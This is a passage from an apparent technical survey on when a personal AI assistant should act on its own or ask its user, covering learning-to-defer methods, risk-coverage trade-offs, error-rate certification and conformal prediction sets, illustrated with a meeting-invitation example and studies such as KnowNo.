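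The assistant can also reduce q by giving her better information. Montreuil and colleagues propose a system that chooses both an expert and what to show that expert. A piece of information is worth including if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for including it. With one user, the assistant only has to choose what to show her. If showing her the rest of Thursday's calendar lowers q from 0.05 to 0.02, the expected loss falls by 0.6 per question. This is worthwhile unless reading the calendar takes more than about half as much of her attention as the question does.

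The 5% error rate is an assumption, and experiments on deferral don't provide a good estimate of how often people make errors about their own calendars. Madras and colleagues simulated an inconsistent decision-maker by adding noise to the answers for some groups of cases, and reported that deferring still improved the system. But they chose the noise themselves, so their result doesn't show how often a real person would give a different answer to the same invitation.

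The assistant could measure her error rate by showing her some old invitations again. If there are two possible answers and each of hers is independently wrong with probability q, two answers to the same invitation disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 9.5% when q is 0.05. At that rate, she should contradict herself about twice in 20 repeated invitations, but there is a 14% chance that she never does. If she remembers her first answers, she will look more consistent than she is, and if she makes the same mistake both times, the test won't detect it. She also has to answer 20 more questions.

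Her mistakes also affect the assistant's confidence score, because it learns from her recorded answers. Even if it always knows what she would choose on reflection, its predictions will match only 95% of those answers when q = 0.05. If it is right about her considered choice 90% of the time, its predictions will match about 86%. A developer who lowers the threshold to 0.90 for her considered choice should set it at about 0.86 if the score measures agreement with her recorded answers. At 0.90, the assistant would ask more often than the formula recommends.

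### Which of her answers counts?

Suppose she accepts a certain kind of meeting on nine days out of ten. If each answer is right for that day, the assistant's prediction of "accept" is right with probability p = 0.9, and her own answer is wrong with probability q = 0. Acting has an expected loss of 2 and asking has an expected loss of 1, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose that on reflection she would always accept, and that one answer in ten is a slip. Then p = 1 and q = 0.1, so acting has no expected loss, asking has an expected loss of 3, and the assistant should act. Both descriptions fit her record equally well, so more answers of the same kind would not show whether the assistant should ask or act.

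There are good reasons to treat the user's answer as final. The assistant acts in her name, and her considered choice never appears in the data unless someone asks for it, so in practice the builder's assumptions take its place. Also, few people would let a human secretary decide for them just because the secretary was less likely to get the decision wrong, but under the formula the assistant should do this. With q = 0.05, an assistant that is 96% sure should act even if asking would take her no time or effort, because her own answer has a 5% chance of being wrong.

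People misread dates and press the wrong button, and they would not want an assistant to learn and repeat those mistakes. Other fields normally distinguish a person's answer from the truth. Mozannar and colleagues stress that the label and the human's prediction are different even when both come from people. In their example, the label for a chest X-ray might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the prediction comes from a radiologist outside that group. A user has no panel of colleagues who can say what she wants, but her own answers on several days could take the panel's place.

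A reasonable compromise is to accept her answer as correct unless she later reverses it, for example by cancelling a meeting the next day and saying she shouldn't have accepted it. The assistant can then observe q, and she remains the judge of her own mistakes. This method misses mistakes she doesn't notice or bother to correct, and a cancellation alone is ambiguous because her plans may have changed.

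### Using her answer as evidence

Deferral takes the expert's answer as the system's final decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can waste information. In its example, there are four possible labels, one for each combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model knows only the first fact and the expert knows only the second, so each can narrow the choice to two labels, and the system is right half the time whichever of them decides. If the expert instead tells the model the second fact, the model is always right.

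Learning to Ask uses a standard predictor, which receives only the case, and an enriched predictor, which also receives the expert's feedback. The feedback can be an opinion, a missing fact or a statement of uncertainty. Given a limit on the share of cases in which the system may ask, the best policy is to ask where feedback would reduce the expected loss most. An assistant allowed four questions a week should therefore use them on the four invitations where the user's answer would help most, which are not always the four it is least sure about.

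Pugnana and colleagues first tested Learning to Ask on synthetic data in which the model and a simulated expert each saw two of four relevant features. When they trained all its parts together, it beat deferral however often the expert was consulted. They then used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians. They simulated an expert by drawing findings at random, in proportion to how many of the physicians had reported them. When this expert said only whether the patient was healthy, Learning to Ask did no better than deferral. When the feedback was instead the share of physicians who reported each of four conditions, its accuracy was up to about 5% higher than deferral's.

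That gain is less useful for a personal assistant than it sounds, because it was largest when the system asked about 90% of the X-rays. The system beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when it asked about at least 95%. The richer feedback also pooled several physicians' opinions, which one expert could not have supplied. Pugnana and colleagues proved realizable consistency for the version that trains all the parts together, but did not prove Bayes-consistency.

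If the user's answer is right by definition, a predictor enriched with that answer cannot improve on it. The method is more promising when the assistant asks about something other than the decision itself. The answer to "Are you keeping Thursday afternoons free this month?" might settle five invitations. Treating a direct answer as only evidence of what the user wants is riskier. Suppose there are two possible answers, the assistant is 98% sure that her considered choice is to decline, and she says "accept". If her answer has a 5% chance of differing from her considered choice (q = 0.05), Bayes' rule still gives a 72% probability that she would decline on reflection. An enriched predictor that followed this calculation would overrule her. The assistant could reasonably ask whether she had noticed the clash with her train, but if she repeats her answer, it should accept the meeting.

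*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies numerical answers that the system can correct. If a weather model tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts two degrees too high, its forecasts are worth buying once the system has learned to subtract two. On each round, the system either uses its own free prediction or pays an expert for an answer. It must choose a rule for correcting the answer before seeing it, but the rule can base the size of the correction on how far the answer is from the system's own prediction. Early on, an expert can look worse than it is because the system hasn't yet learned how to correct it, so the method keeps buying answers that might prove useful later.

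Under assumptions that include linear models of the expected errors, the total extra loss after T rounds, compared with an ideal policy of the same form, grows no faster than √T log(T + 1), so the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. On four test streams, one synthetic and three based on weather records, the method's total loss was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used the answers unchanged. Much of the benefit seems to come from the correction itself. When Montreuil and colleagues added the same correction to a simpler way of choosing experts, it matched their method on three of the four streams.

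This kind of correction suits a user who says a call will take 30 minutes when her calls usually last 45, because the assistant may be able to see afterwards how long the call lasted. But the method assumes that the system observes the true outcome on every round, whether or not it asked. If the assistant declines an invitation without asking her, nobody finds out what she would have said. The method also assumes that asking does not change the outcome. That is a safe assumption for the weather, but she may keep a call short because she was asked how long it would take.

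### Adapting to a new expert from a few decisions

Most deferral systems learn the strengths of particular experts and need retraining for each new one. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small context set of examples, each containing a case, its right answer and the expert's answer. A neural network summarises these examples, and the model uses the summary to compute its score for deferring. One version gives more weight to examples that resemble the current case, so an expert who is poor overall can still receive the cases they are good at.

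In a simple test with context sets of 60 examples, the system never deferred to an expert who was right 1% of the time, and it passed all the hard cases to one who was right 95% of the time. A system trained on the average expert treated the two identically. Tailor and colleagues also tested the method on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with context sets of 50 to 140 examples. They trained it on ten artificial experts, each perfect on one or a few classes and less reliable on the rest, and replaced five of them for the evaluation. The method's advantage over the average-expert system shrank as the experts' abilities became more alike.

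*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed for training, to as few as 20 per expert on one set of photographs. The researchers use these answers to train a model that predicts whether each expert would label other images correctly. They then use the model to generate artificial expert answers for the whole training set, and train Tailor and colleagues' system on them. They report that performance rapidly approaches that of a system trained on every expert's real answers.

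This study is a misleading guide to the meeting assistant, even though both have twenty decisions for fitting. The study's ten experts were artificial. On the photographs, each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, so two examples per class were enough to show an expert's whole pattern. The method also used the right answers for the entire training set, and only the experts' answers were scarce.

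Both systems learn where an expert's answers differ from a correct answer that is the same for everyone. If a user's answer is right by definition, every example in her context set shows an expert making no mistakes, and all users look the same to the system. The part of the model that predicts the answer doesn't take the context set as input, so it would make the same prediction about a Friday evening invitation for someone who loves working late and someone who never does. To learn preferences, the predictor would need the user's past decisions as input too.

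The context set could help if it paired her quick answers with her considered ones, because it might then show which invitations she tends to misjudge. But with q = 0.05, the assistant should expect only one mistake in 20 pairs, with a 36% chance of none. One mistake is not enough to show whether she is careless about evenings, suppliers or anything else.

Neither method limits the error rate for a particular user. Tailor and colleagues assume that each new expert comes from the same population as those in training, and they leave experts whose behavior later changes to future work. They also tried their neural-network version without any context set, and it made almost 99% of the decisions itself. They consider this safe, since a system that has no data on an expert has no reason to defer to that expert. A personal assistant that has no data on its user should ask instead.

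## How many decisions can it take alone at a given error rate?

An assistant's threshold for acting without asking determines how often it acts and what share of those actions are wrong. The threshold can range from always asking, which avoids all mistakes, to never asking, which allows every mistake the predictor makes. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls the relation between the action rate and the error rate the risk-coverage trade-off, and its plot is a risk-coverage curve.

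For the 20 calibration invitations, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.9 cut the action rate from 100% to 35% and the error rate from 25% to 0%. The error rate fell only because the wrong predictions tended to have low scores. If the scores were random, raising the threshold would make the user answer more questions, but the error rate would stay near 25%.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve. The first is to set a maximum error rate and act as often as possible within it. For a user who tolerates one wrong action in ten, that here means a threshold of 0.8, which gives an error rate of 8%. The second is to fix the action rate and make as few mistakes as possible. A user who will answer no more than four questions in 20 needs an action rate of 80%, which means a threshold of 0.6 and an error rate of 19%.

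Both targets are averages, so an assistant can meet them while making bad decisions near the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 adds four actions, two of which are wrong. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question, those four actions avoid four questions but do as much harm as 40. Under Chow's rule, the assistant would ask in all four cases, because the rule uses the probability for each decision instead of an average. A user can state an error target more easily than she can say how much worse a mistake is than a question, but an assistant that uses up its whole error allowance may act when she would much rather have been asked.

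### How far the curve is from ideal

The best possible curve depends on how often the predictor is right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right prediction above every wrong one. If the predictor is right in a share *a* of cases, the ideal system makes no mistakes until its action rate exceeds *a*. At a higher action rate *r*, its error rate is 1 − *a*/*r*. The invitation predictor is right 75% of the time, so with perfect ranking it could handle 15 of the 20 invitations without a mistake. At an action rate of 80%, its error rate would be 6% instead of 19%.

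Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources: answers that nobody could predict from the input, a predictor too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. The first can be large for a single user, whose answers may depend on moods the assistant can't observe. Better ranking can close part of the gap, but it usually requires new information, such as how busy the user is that day. Temperature scaling did not improve the ranking in their experiments.

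El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how often an assistant can act if it must never be wrong. If the user follows a fixed rule from a known family, the assistant can keep every rule that fits all her past answers and act only when the remaining rules agree. If "decline everything after four" and "decline suppliers after three" both fit her record, it declines a supplier at five but asks about a colleague at five. No other method that guarantees zero mistakes can act more often. With a finite family of rules, the share of cases in which it has to ask falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of past decisions. With an infinite family, this may not hold. For rules that separate answers with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a case in which the assistant must always ask. The method also assumes that the user never departs from her rule, so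 a single refusal made because she was tired could eliminate the correct rule.

Two assistants' accuracy should be compared when both make the same share of decisions alone. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

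Zhang and colleagues used this approach to compare an external confidence threshold with training that teaches a language model to abstain. When both answered the same share of questions, one leading form of abstention training produced fewer errors, but because its answers were better, not because it was better at choosing which to withhold. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had answered wrongly, and a good external confidence score did equally well. When they trained models only for accuracy and then added an external threshold, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with that form of abstention training. These were factual questions, but the result also favours an external threshold for a personal assistant, since the user can raise it before a delicate week without retraining the model.

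### Predicting data-sharing permissions

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (prepared for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) reports the most relevant measurements, which come from a study of data sharing. Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant saw 20 requests in areas such as travel, health and finance, and decided which pieces of personal data the assistant could share with which tool. Booking a flight, for example, might require a name, a date of birth and a passport number. The possible answers were "always share", "share but ask me next time", "don't share but ask me next time" and "never share".

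For the prediction experiments, Wu and colleagues kept only "always" and "never" answers from participants who had given such answers to at least five requests. This left 181 people and 7,563 decisions, or about 42 per person, close to the 40 invitations in the running example. They had allowed sharing in 5,244 decisions and refused it in 2,319.

Wu and colleagues compared three predictors. The first gave a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, a description of the user and her past decisions, and asked it for a prediction and a confidence score. The second used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people who have answered similarly. The third, a hybrid, gave the language model the most confident collaborative-filtering predictions as extra examples. To test them, the researchers divided the requests into five groups and predicted the decisions in each group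 from those in the other four.

| Predictor | Accuracy when deciding everything | Action rate at a strict threshold | Accuracy among those actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 27.3% | 95.8% |
| Language model | 84.4% | 18.8% | 89.9% |
| Hybrid | 85.1% | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The hybrid predicted best when it had to make every decision. At the strict thresholds, collaborative filtering acted more often and made fewer mistakes, so its score was better at identifying safe decisions. However, collaborative filtering cannot make predictions about a kind of data that nobody in the records has been asked about, and an assistant will keep encountering new kinds.

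At its strict threshold, the hybrid would have decided 11 of the average participant's 42 requests alone, with just over half a mistake among them, and left her to answer the other 31. A predictor that is right on 85.1% of requests could have decided nearly 36 of the 42 without a mistake if it had ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one by confidence. Part of that gap may be due to choices that no predictor could have foreseen.

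Accuracy also doesn't distinguish unwanted disclosures from needless refusals. When the hybrid made every decision, it allowed 15.2% of the disclosures that users had refused (roughly 350) and blocked 14.8% of those they had allowed (roughly 780). A user can usually reverse a refusal by sharing the data later, but she can't take back her passport number once it's shared, so an assistant should normally need more confidence to share than to refuse.

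### The value of a short history

The hybrid improved quickly as it saw more of a user's past requests, each of which could involve several pieces of data.

| Past requests available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% |

The starting accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that allowed everything would have been right on 69.3% of the decisions, though it would have shared all the data that users wanted to withhold. Most of the later improvement came from the first few requests, which is encouraging for an assistant with little data.

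Accuracy also varied widely between users. When the hybrid decided everything, its accuracy was 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. Some of this spread is due to chance, because there were so few decisions per person. If all users were equally predictable and their decisions independent, chance alone would put the best fifth at about 93% and the worst at about 77%. The actual gap was wider, so some users were harder to predict than others.

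Accuracy was only 49.0% for one erratic user, who generally shared data about travel, health and the home but refused in finance, shopping and social life. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model applied patterns from one group of areas to the other. A person who follows a clear rule can still look erratic to an assistant that has seen too few of her choices in some areas.

The hybrid's accuracy also varied with the type of data. It predicted every decision about fitness goals correctly but only 59.1% of those about payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the disclosures that users would have allowed. Wu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for different users or areas, though setting each threshold would require enough decisions from that user or area.

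### Reasons for caution about the 94.4%

The participants responded only to invented scenarios, on a website in a session of about 18 minutes, and none of their data was sent to anyone. They might have been more careful with a real passport number, or less careful on a busy day. The study also didn't follow anyone for months, so it can't show how quickly a record of permissions goes out of date.

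The discarded answers matter more because they come from the cases an assistant most needs to recognise, where the user wants to be asked next time. In the scenarios that requested only necessary data, "always" made up 33.8% of answers and "never" 10.7%, so people wanted to be asked again in more than half of cases. The experiment measured performance only on the "always" and "never" answers. If the assistant also asked in all the excluded cases, its action rate at the strict threshold would fall from 25.9% to roughly 12% of all requests. It might instead act confidently in some of them, which would ignore the user's wish to be consulted even if its guess was correct.

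The study also treats a participant's answer as correct even when she misunderstood the request. Participants who wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor trained on such answers may learn to overshare.

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy across a range of thresholds and reported some of the best results, but gave no guarantee for new data. The threshold that looks best on one set of decisions usually does so partly by luck, and will probably do a little worse on new ones. A user who wants an error limit needs to allow for that difference.

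### How to certify a threshold

Suppose an assistant acts 59 times without a mistake. If its true error rate were 5%, there would be only a 4.8% chance of such a clean run, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is 0.048. The user can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The same reasoning works when there are mistakes. For e mistakes in n actions, the upper bound b is the error rate at which e or fewer mistakes would have a small probability δ:

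sum over j from 0 to e of C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n actions are wrong. This binomial bound needs no assumption about the confidence scores. It does require the decisions to be independent draws from a source that stays the same.

An assistant that tries several thresholds and keeps the best has several chances to be lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tried, and they keep that number small by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. For m calibration decisions, the method works as follows:

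1. Sort the decisions by confidence score and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the actions and mistakes at that threshold, and calculate the binomial bound using δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards the lowest threshold still in the running, so that the assistant acts more often. Otherwise move halfway towards the highest.
4. Repeat until k thresholds have had a turn, then return the last threshold and its bound.

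Suppose an assistant has 500 calibration decisions and the user wants 95% confidence that no more than 10% of its actions are wrong. Then k is 9, and each bound uses δ = 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. The counts below are invented.

| Step | Actions | Mistakes | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 12 | 4.8% | 9.4% | lower |
| 2 | 375 | 33 | 8.8% | 13.2% | higher |
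| 3 | 312 | 20 | 6.4% | 10.8% | higher |
| 4 | 281 | 15 | 5.3% | 9.7% | lower |
| 5 | 296 | 17 | 5.7% | 10.1% | higher |
| 6 | 288 | 15 | 5.2% | 9.5% | lower |
| 7 | 292 | 16 | 5.5% | 9.8% | lower |
| 8 | 294 | 17 | 5.8% | 10.2% | higher |
| 9 | 293 | 16 | 5.5% | 9.8% | stop |

The assistant can act on 293 of the 500 decisions, an action rate of 59%. Without the bound, it could have acted on 375, with an observed error rate of 8.8%, which is also below 10%. The bound therefore means that the user answers 82 more questions per 500 decisions. Part of this increase comes from trying nine thresholds. If the developer had chosen the final threshold in advance and tested only that one, its bound would have been 8.2%.

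A target of 5% is much harder to certify. With nine thresholds, the assistant needs at least 102 actions without a mistake, 144 with one, or 180 with two. The meeting example has only 20 calibration decisions.

The search can also miss a good threshold when data are scarce. Suppose another assistant makes one mistake in its 125 most confident predictions, two in its top 200 and five in its top 250. The top 200 would meet the 5% target, with a bound of 4.5%. But the search starts at 250, where the bound is 5.5%, and moves to 125, where it is 5.7% because the sample is smaller. It then moves to even smaller samples, whose bounds are worse, and never tries 200. This was much less of a danger in Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments, which used thousands of calibration images. A developer should also keep the best threshold that passed, because the last one tried may have failed.

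The proof sketch applies the binomial bound to each threshold as if the developer had chosen it beforehand, but the search picks each one after seeing the mistakes at earlier ones. The sketch corrects for only the nine thresholds that the search tried, although it could have tried almost any of the 500. Dividing δ by 500 would fix this, but it would raise the final bound in the example from 9.8% to about 12.1%. That correction covers the worst case, and the true effect is probably much smaller. A simpler remedy is to choose nine thresholds before looking at the calibration answers, test them all and divide δ by nine.

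Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on standard photo datasets, with a δ of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, they used about 5,000 calibration images and certified an error rate below 1%. The system classified 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, they used about 25,000 calibration images and counted a classification as right if the correct label was among the system's top five. The system then classified 59% of images with a certified error rate below 2%. In every reported test, the error rate stayed below the bound, and the bounds were close to the observed rates because the samples were large.

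The certificate covers the average error rate across all future actions, so most of the mistakes could still fall on one kind of invitation. It also covers only one error target (*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, 2026). If a user tries limits of 5%, 8% and 10% and keeps the result she likes best, she again raises the chance that the result is due to luck. The certificate doesn't guarantee an action rate either. The 59% in the example is an estimate from 500 decisions, and the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower.

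### Confidence intervals for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same idea to answers from language models. The developer fixes a list of K thresholds in advance, calculates an upper bound for each using δ/K, and chooses the one with the highest action rate among those whose bounds meet the target. If no bound meets the target, the method returns no threshold and the system should always abstain.

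They compare the binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, with a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality:

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 16 mistakes in 293 actions and the same correction for nine thresholds, the simpler formula gives a bound of 14.9%, compared with 9.8% for the binomial bound. An assistant using the simpler formula would therefore ask many unnecessary questions.

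Dong and Shinnou tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which requires written answers. To score confidence, they sampled ten responses per question and measured how much the responses varied in meaning. They repeated each test 100 times, each time using a random half of the data for calibration and the other half for testing.

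At a 5% error target on TriviaQA, the Hoeffding bound gave no threshold in any of the 100 trials for six of the seven models. The binomial bound gave one in every trial for four models, which then answered between 57% and 72% of questions, but in only one trial for Vicuna-7B. At a 10% target, the binomial bound gave a threshold in every trial for all seven models, which answered between 52% and almost 100% of questions.

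The average error rate was usually below the target, but this is only weak evidence that the guarantee held, because the guarantee limits how often a calibration sample leads to an error rate above the target. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA at the 5% target, the error rate averaged 4.2% across trials, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, about one trial in ten exceeded 5%, though some of those would be due to chance in the test half of the data.

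The guarantee also counts a trial that finds no threshold as a success. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, the binomial bound gave a threshold for a 5% error target in only 14 of 100 trials, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. When a target is barely achievable, the calibration samples that pass are disproportionately those that happened to contain few errors. A user whose assistant has just gained permission to act after many failed attempts has the same reason to be wary.

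The experiments also differ from the theorem in using the full δ for each threshold, whereas the theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, in which a developer tests thresholds in a predetermined order and stops at the first failure. That procedure needs no division, because a bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by chance. But the published algorithm continues after failures and keeps the last threshold that passes, so bad thresholds have more chances to be accepted. The experiments show that the approach is useful in practice, but they do not test the procedure the theorem covers. The proof also needs independent decisions, although Dong and Shinnou state only the weaker assumption of exchangeability.

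In the permission study, the hybrid made about 1,960 decisions at the strict threshold, and about 110 were wrong. If these decisions were independent and the researchers had fixed the threshold beforehand, the binomial upper bound on the error rate would be about 6.5% at 95% confidence. But each participant contributed many related decisions, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same data. Even a valid bound of 6.5% would apply to a request drawn at random from the whole group. The error rate could be far higher for someone as hard to predict as the user whose choices the model got right 49% of the time.

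## What does a conformal prediction set promise the user?

Certifying an error rate below 5% takes at least 59 actions without a mistake, but the assistant in the running example has only 20 calibration decisions. Conformal prediction can give a guarantee with 20, but the guarantee covers a list of options (the prediction set), not a single action.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the data used for fitting. With a target of 90%, it works as follows for the invitations:

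1. For each calibration decision, take the probability that the predictor gave to the answer the user actually chose, and subtract it from one. The result is a nonconformity score, which is high when her answer was one the predictor thought unlikely.
2. Sort the 20 scores from lowest to highest.
3. With n calibration decisions and a permitted miss rate of α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up. Here 21 × 0.9 is 18.9, so the cutoff is the 19th lowest score.
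4. For a new invitation, calculate the score of every possible answer and keep each one that scores at or below the cutoff.

Suppose the predictor gave her actual answer a probability of 0.05 in its worst calibration case and 0.20 in its second worst. The two highest scores are then 0.95 and 0.80. The cutoff is 0.80, so the assistant keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.20.

For the supplier's meeting on Thursday, the predictor gives 0.85 to "decline", 0.10 to "propose another time" and 0.05 to "accept". Only "decline" reaches 0.20, so the assistant declines. For a colleague's invitation, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. Two answers reach 0.20, so the assistant asks the user to choose between them.

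This rule can give odd results because it depends on how likely each alternative is. If the probabilities are 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, only one answer passes and the assistant acts, although it is only 64% sure. If they are 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, two answers pass and it asks, although it is 78% sure. A user for whom a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question would want it to ask both times.

### Why the guarantee holds

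The set contains the user's choice exactly when the score of that choice is at or below the cutoff. If the 20 calibration decisions and the new one are exchangeable, and ties are left aside, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks. It is at or below the cutoff, the 19th lowest calibration score, if it has one of the 19 lowest ranks, which happens with probability 19/21, or about 90.5%. In general, the probability is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is never less than 1 − α.

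The proof also explains why the rank is calculated from n + 1 rather than n. A developer who took the 90th percentile of the 20 scores would use the 18th lowest, and the coverage would be 18/21, or 86%. If the required rank is above n, no score is high enough and the set must include every option. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) handles this case by adding an infinite score to the calibration scores. With 20 decisions, the highest coverage a set can guarantee without having to include every option is 20/21, or about 95%.

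The proof doesn't require the predictor to be good or its probabilities to be calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores give valid sets, though useless ones. With random scores and the same 20 decisions, the coverage would still be 90.5%, but the average set would contain 2.7 of the three answers. About 3% of sets would contain only one answer, and that answer would be wrong two times out of three.

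Because the guarantee is marginal, coverage over a particular user's 20 decisions can be noticeably higher or lower than 90.5%.

A developer can choose a different score. The one above gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are accurate, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that it tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. An alternative method, adaptive prediction sets, scores each answer by adding its probability to those of all likelier answers. For the colleague's invitation, the second-likeliest answer would score 0.35 + 0.55 = 0.90.

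Both scores aim for small or well-balanced sets, but an assistant can avoid asking the user only when the set has one option. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) introduces a score that penalises any set with more than one option and adds a smaller penalty for each option. Adding options to a set that already has two increases the penalty only slightly, because the assistant has to ask anyway. In one example with ten possible answers, the set grows from one option straight to seven. In tests on images and multiple-choice questions, the new score sometimes increased the frequency of single-option sets by more than 20%, with little change in average set size.

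When more prediction sets contain a single option, the assistant asks fewer questions, but its actions aren't necessarily safer. The total share of sets that miss the user's choice stays about the same, so if the larger sets miss less often, the single-option sets must account for more of the misses.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used the size of the prediction set to decide whether a robot should act or ask. As far as they knew, their system, KnowNo, was the first to apply conformal prediction to planning in language. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is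 right, and the probabilities it gives to the five answer letters become the confidence scores. Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids penalizing longer options, since a longer sentence usually gets a lower probability just because of its length.

If the prediction set contains one step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 scenarios. They set a stricter target than the nominal one so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible calibration samples, not just on average. Labelling 400 examples took about four hours for tasks with several steps. A user who receives ten invitations a week would need 40 weeks to supply as many decisions.

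If each step of a three-step task had 90% coverage and the misses were independent, all three sets would contain the right step only 73% of the time. The steps are also not exchangeable, because each depends on what the robot did before. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each task by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct step. The guarantee then applies to the whole task, though the assistant will ask more often at each step. Suppose an assistant moves a client meeting by declining the old time, choosing a new one and writing to the client. If the model gives the correct steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, the task's score is 0.3. With a calibrated threshold of 0.25, all three sets contain the correct step.

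In the test most like a personal assistant's work, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. The person liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the instructions included only some of these preferences. The target success rate was 75%. "Simple Set" in the table is a baseline that adds options until their probabilities reach a set total, chosen so that its plans would succeed as often as KnowNo's.

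| Method | Task success | Steps with a question | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 38% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 trials, the success rate would typically vary by about six percentage points by chance, so its close match with the target is partly luck. The gap between 74% and 38% is far too large to be due to chance, but the robot reached 74% by asking at least one question in nearly every task.

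These question rates are out of date. They come from PaLM-2, a Google model from 2023, and a better model needs fewer questions for the same guarantee. In a kitchen test by Ren and colleagues with a target of 85%, the plan was right 87% of the time with both PaLM-2 and the weaker GPT-3.5, but the system asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) also found that stronger language models produce smaller sets at the same coverage. The guarantee did not depend on PaLM-2, and a developer can recalibrate with any model.

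### What changed in 2026

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". The robot acts if the prediction set contains a single description and asks if it contains several options. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction. In the invitations example, the assistant would recognise that none of its draft replies will do and ask the user to write one.

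Yuan and colleagues also require the set to contain every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo requires only one. If someone asks for a soda and either of two brands would do, KnowNo can fetch one of them, while the newer system should ask. Asking prevents the robot from guessing a preference the person has not stated, but the question is unnecessary when the person doesn't care which brand they get.

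The system also got better probabilities from the model by splitting the question in two. If the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model first lists what she might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then rates the options under each one. With 80 calibration scenarios and a target of 85%, this version reached the target on all three test tasks while asking less often than the alternatives. A version that reasoned step by step before rating the options treated almost every instruction as ambiguous and asked nearly 100% of the time. Clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15%, and retraining on the corrections added another 15% in the two tests on a real robot. Each gain was about three trials out of 20.

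In both systems the person answers a question and the robot proceeds. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) studies longer conversations, in which the person proposes a set of answers, the system replies with its own set, and the person can revise. The system's replies affect what the person says next, so old conversations are a poor basis for calibration.

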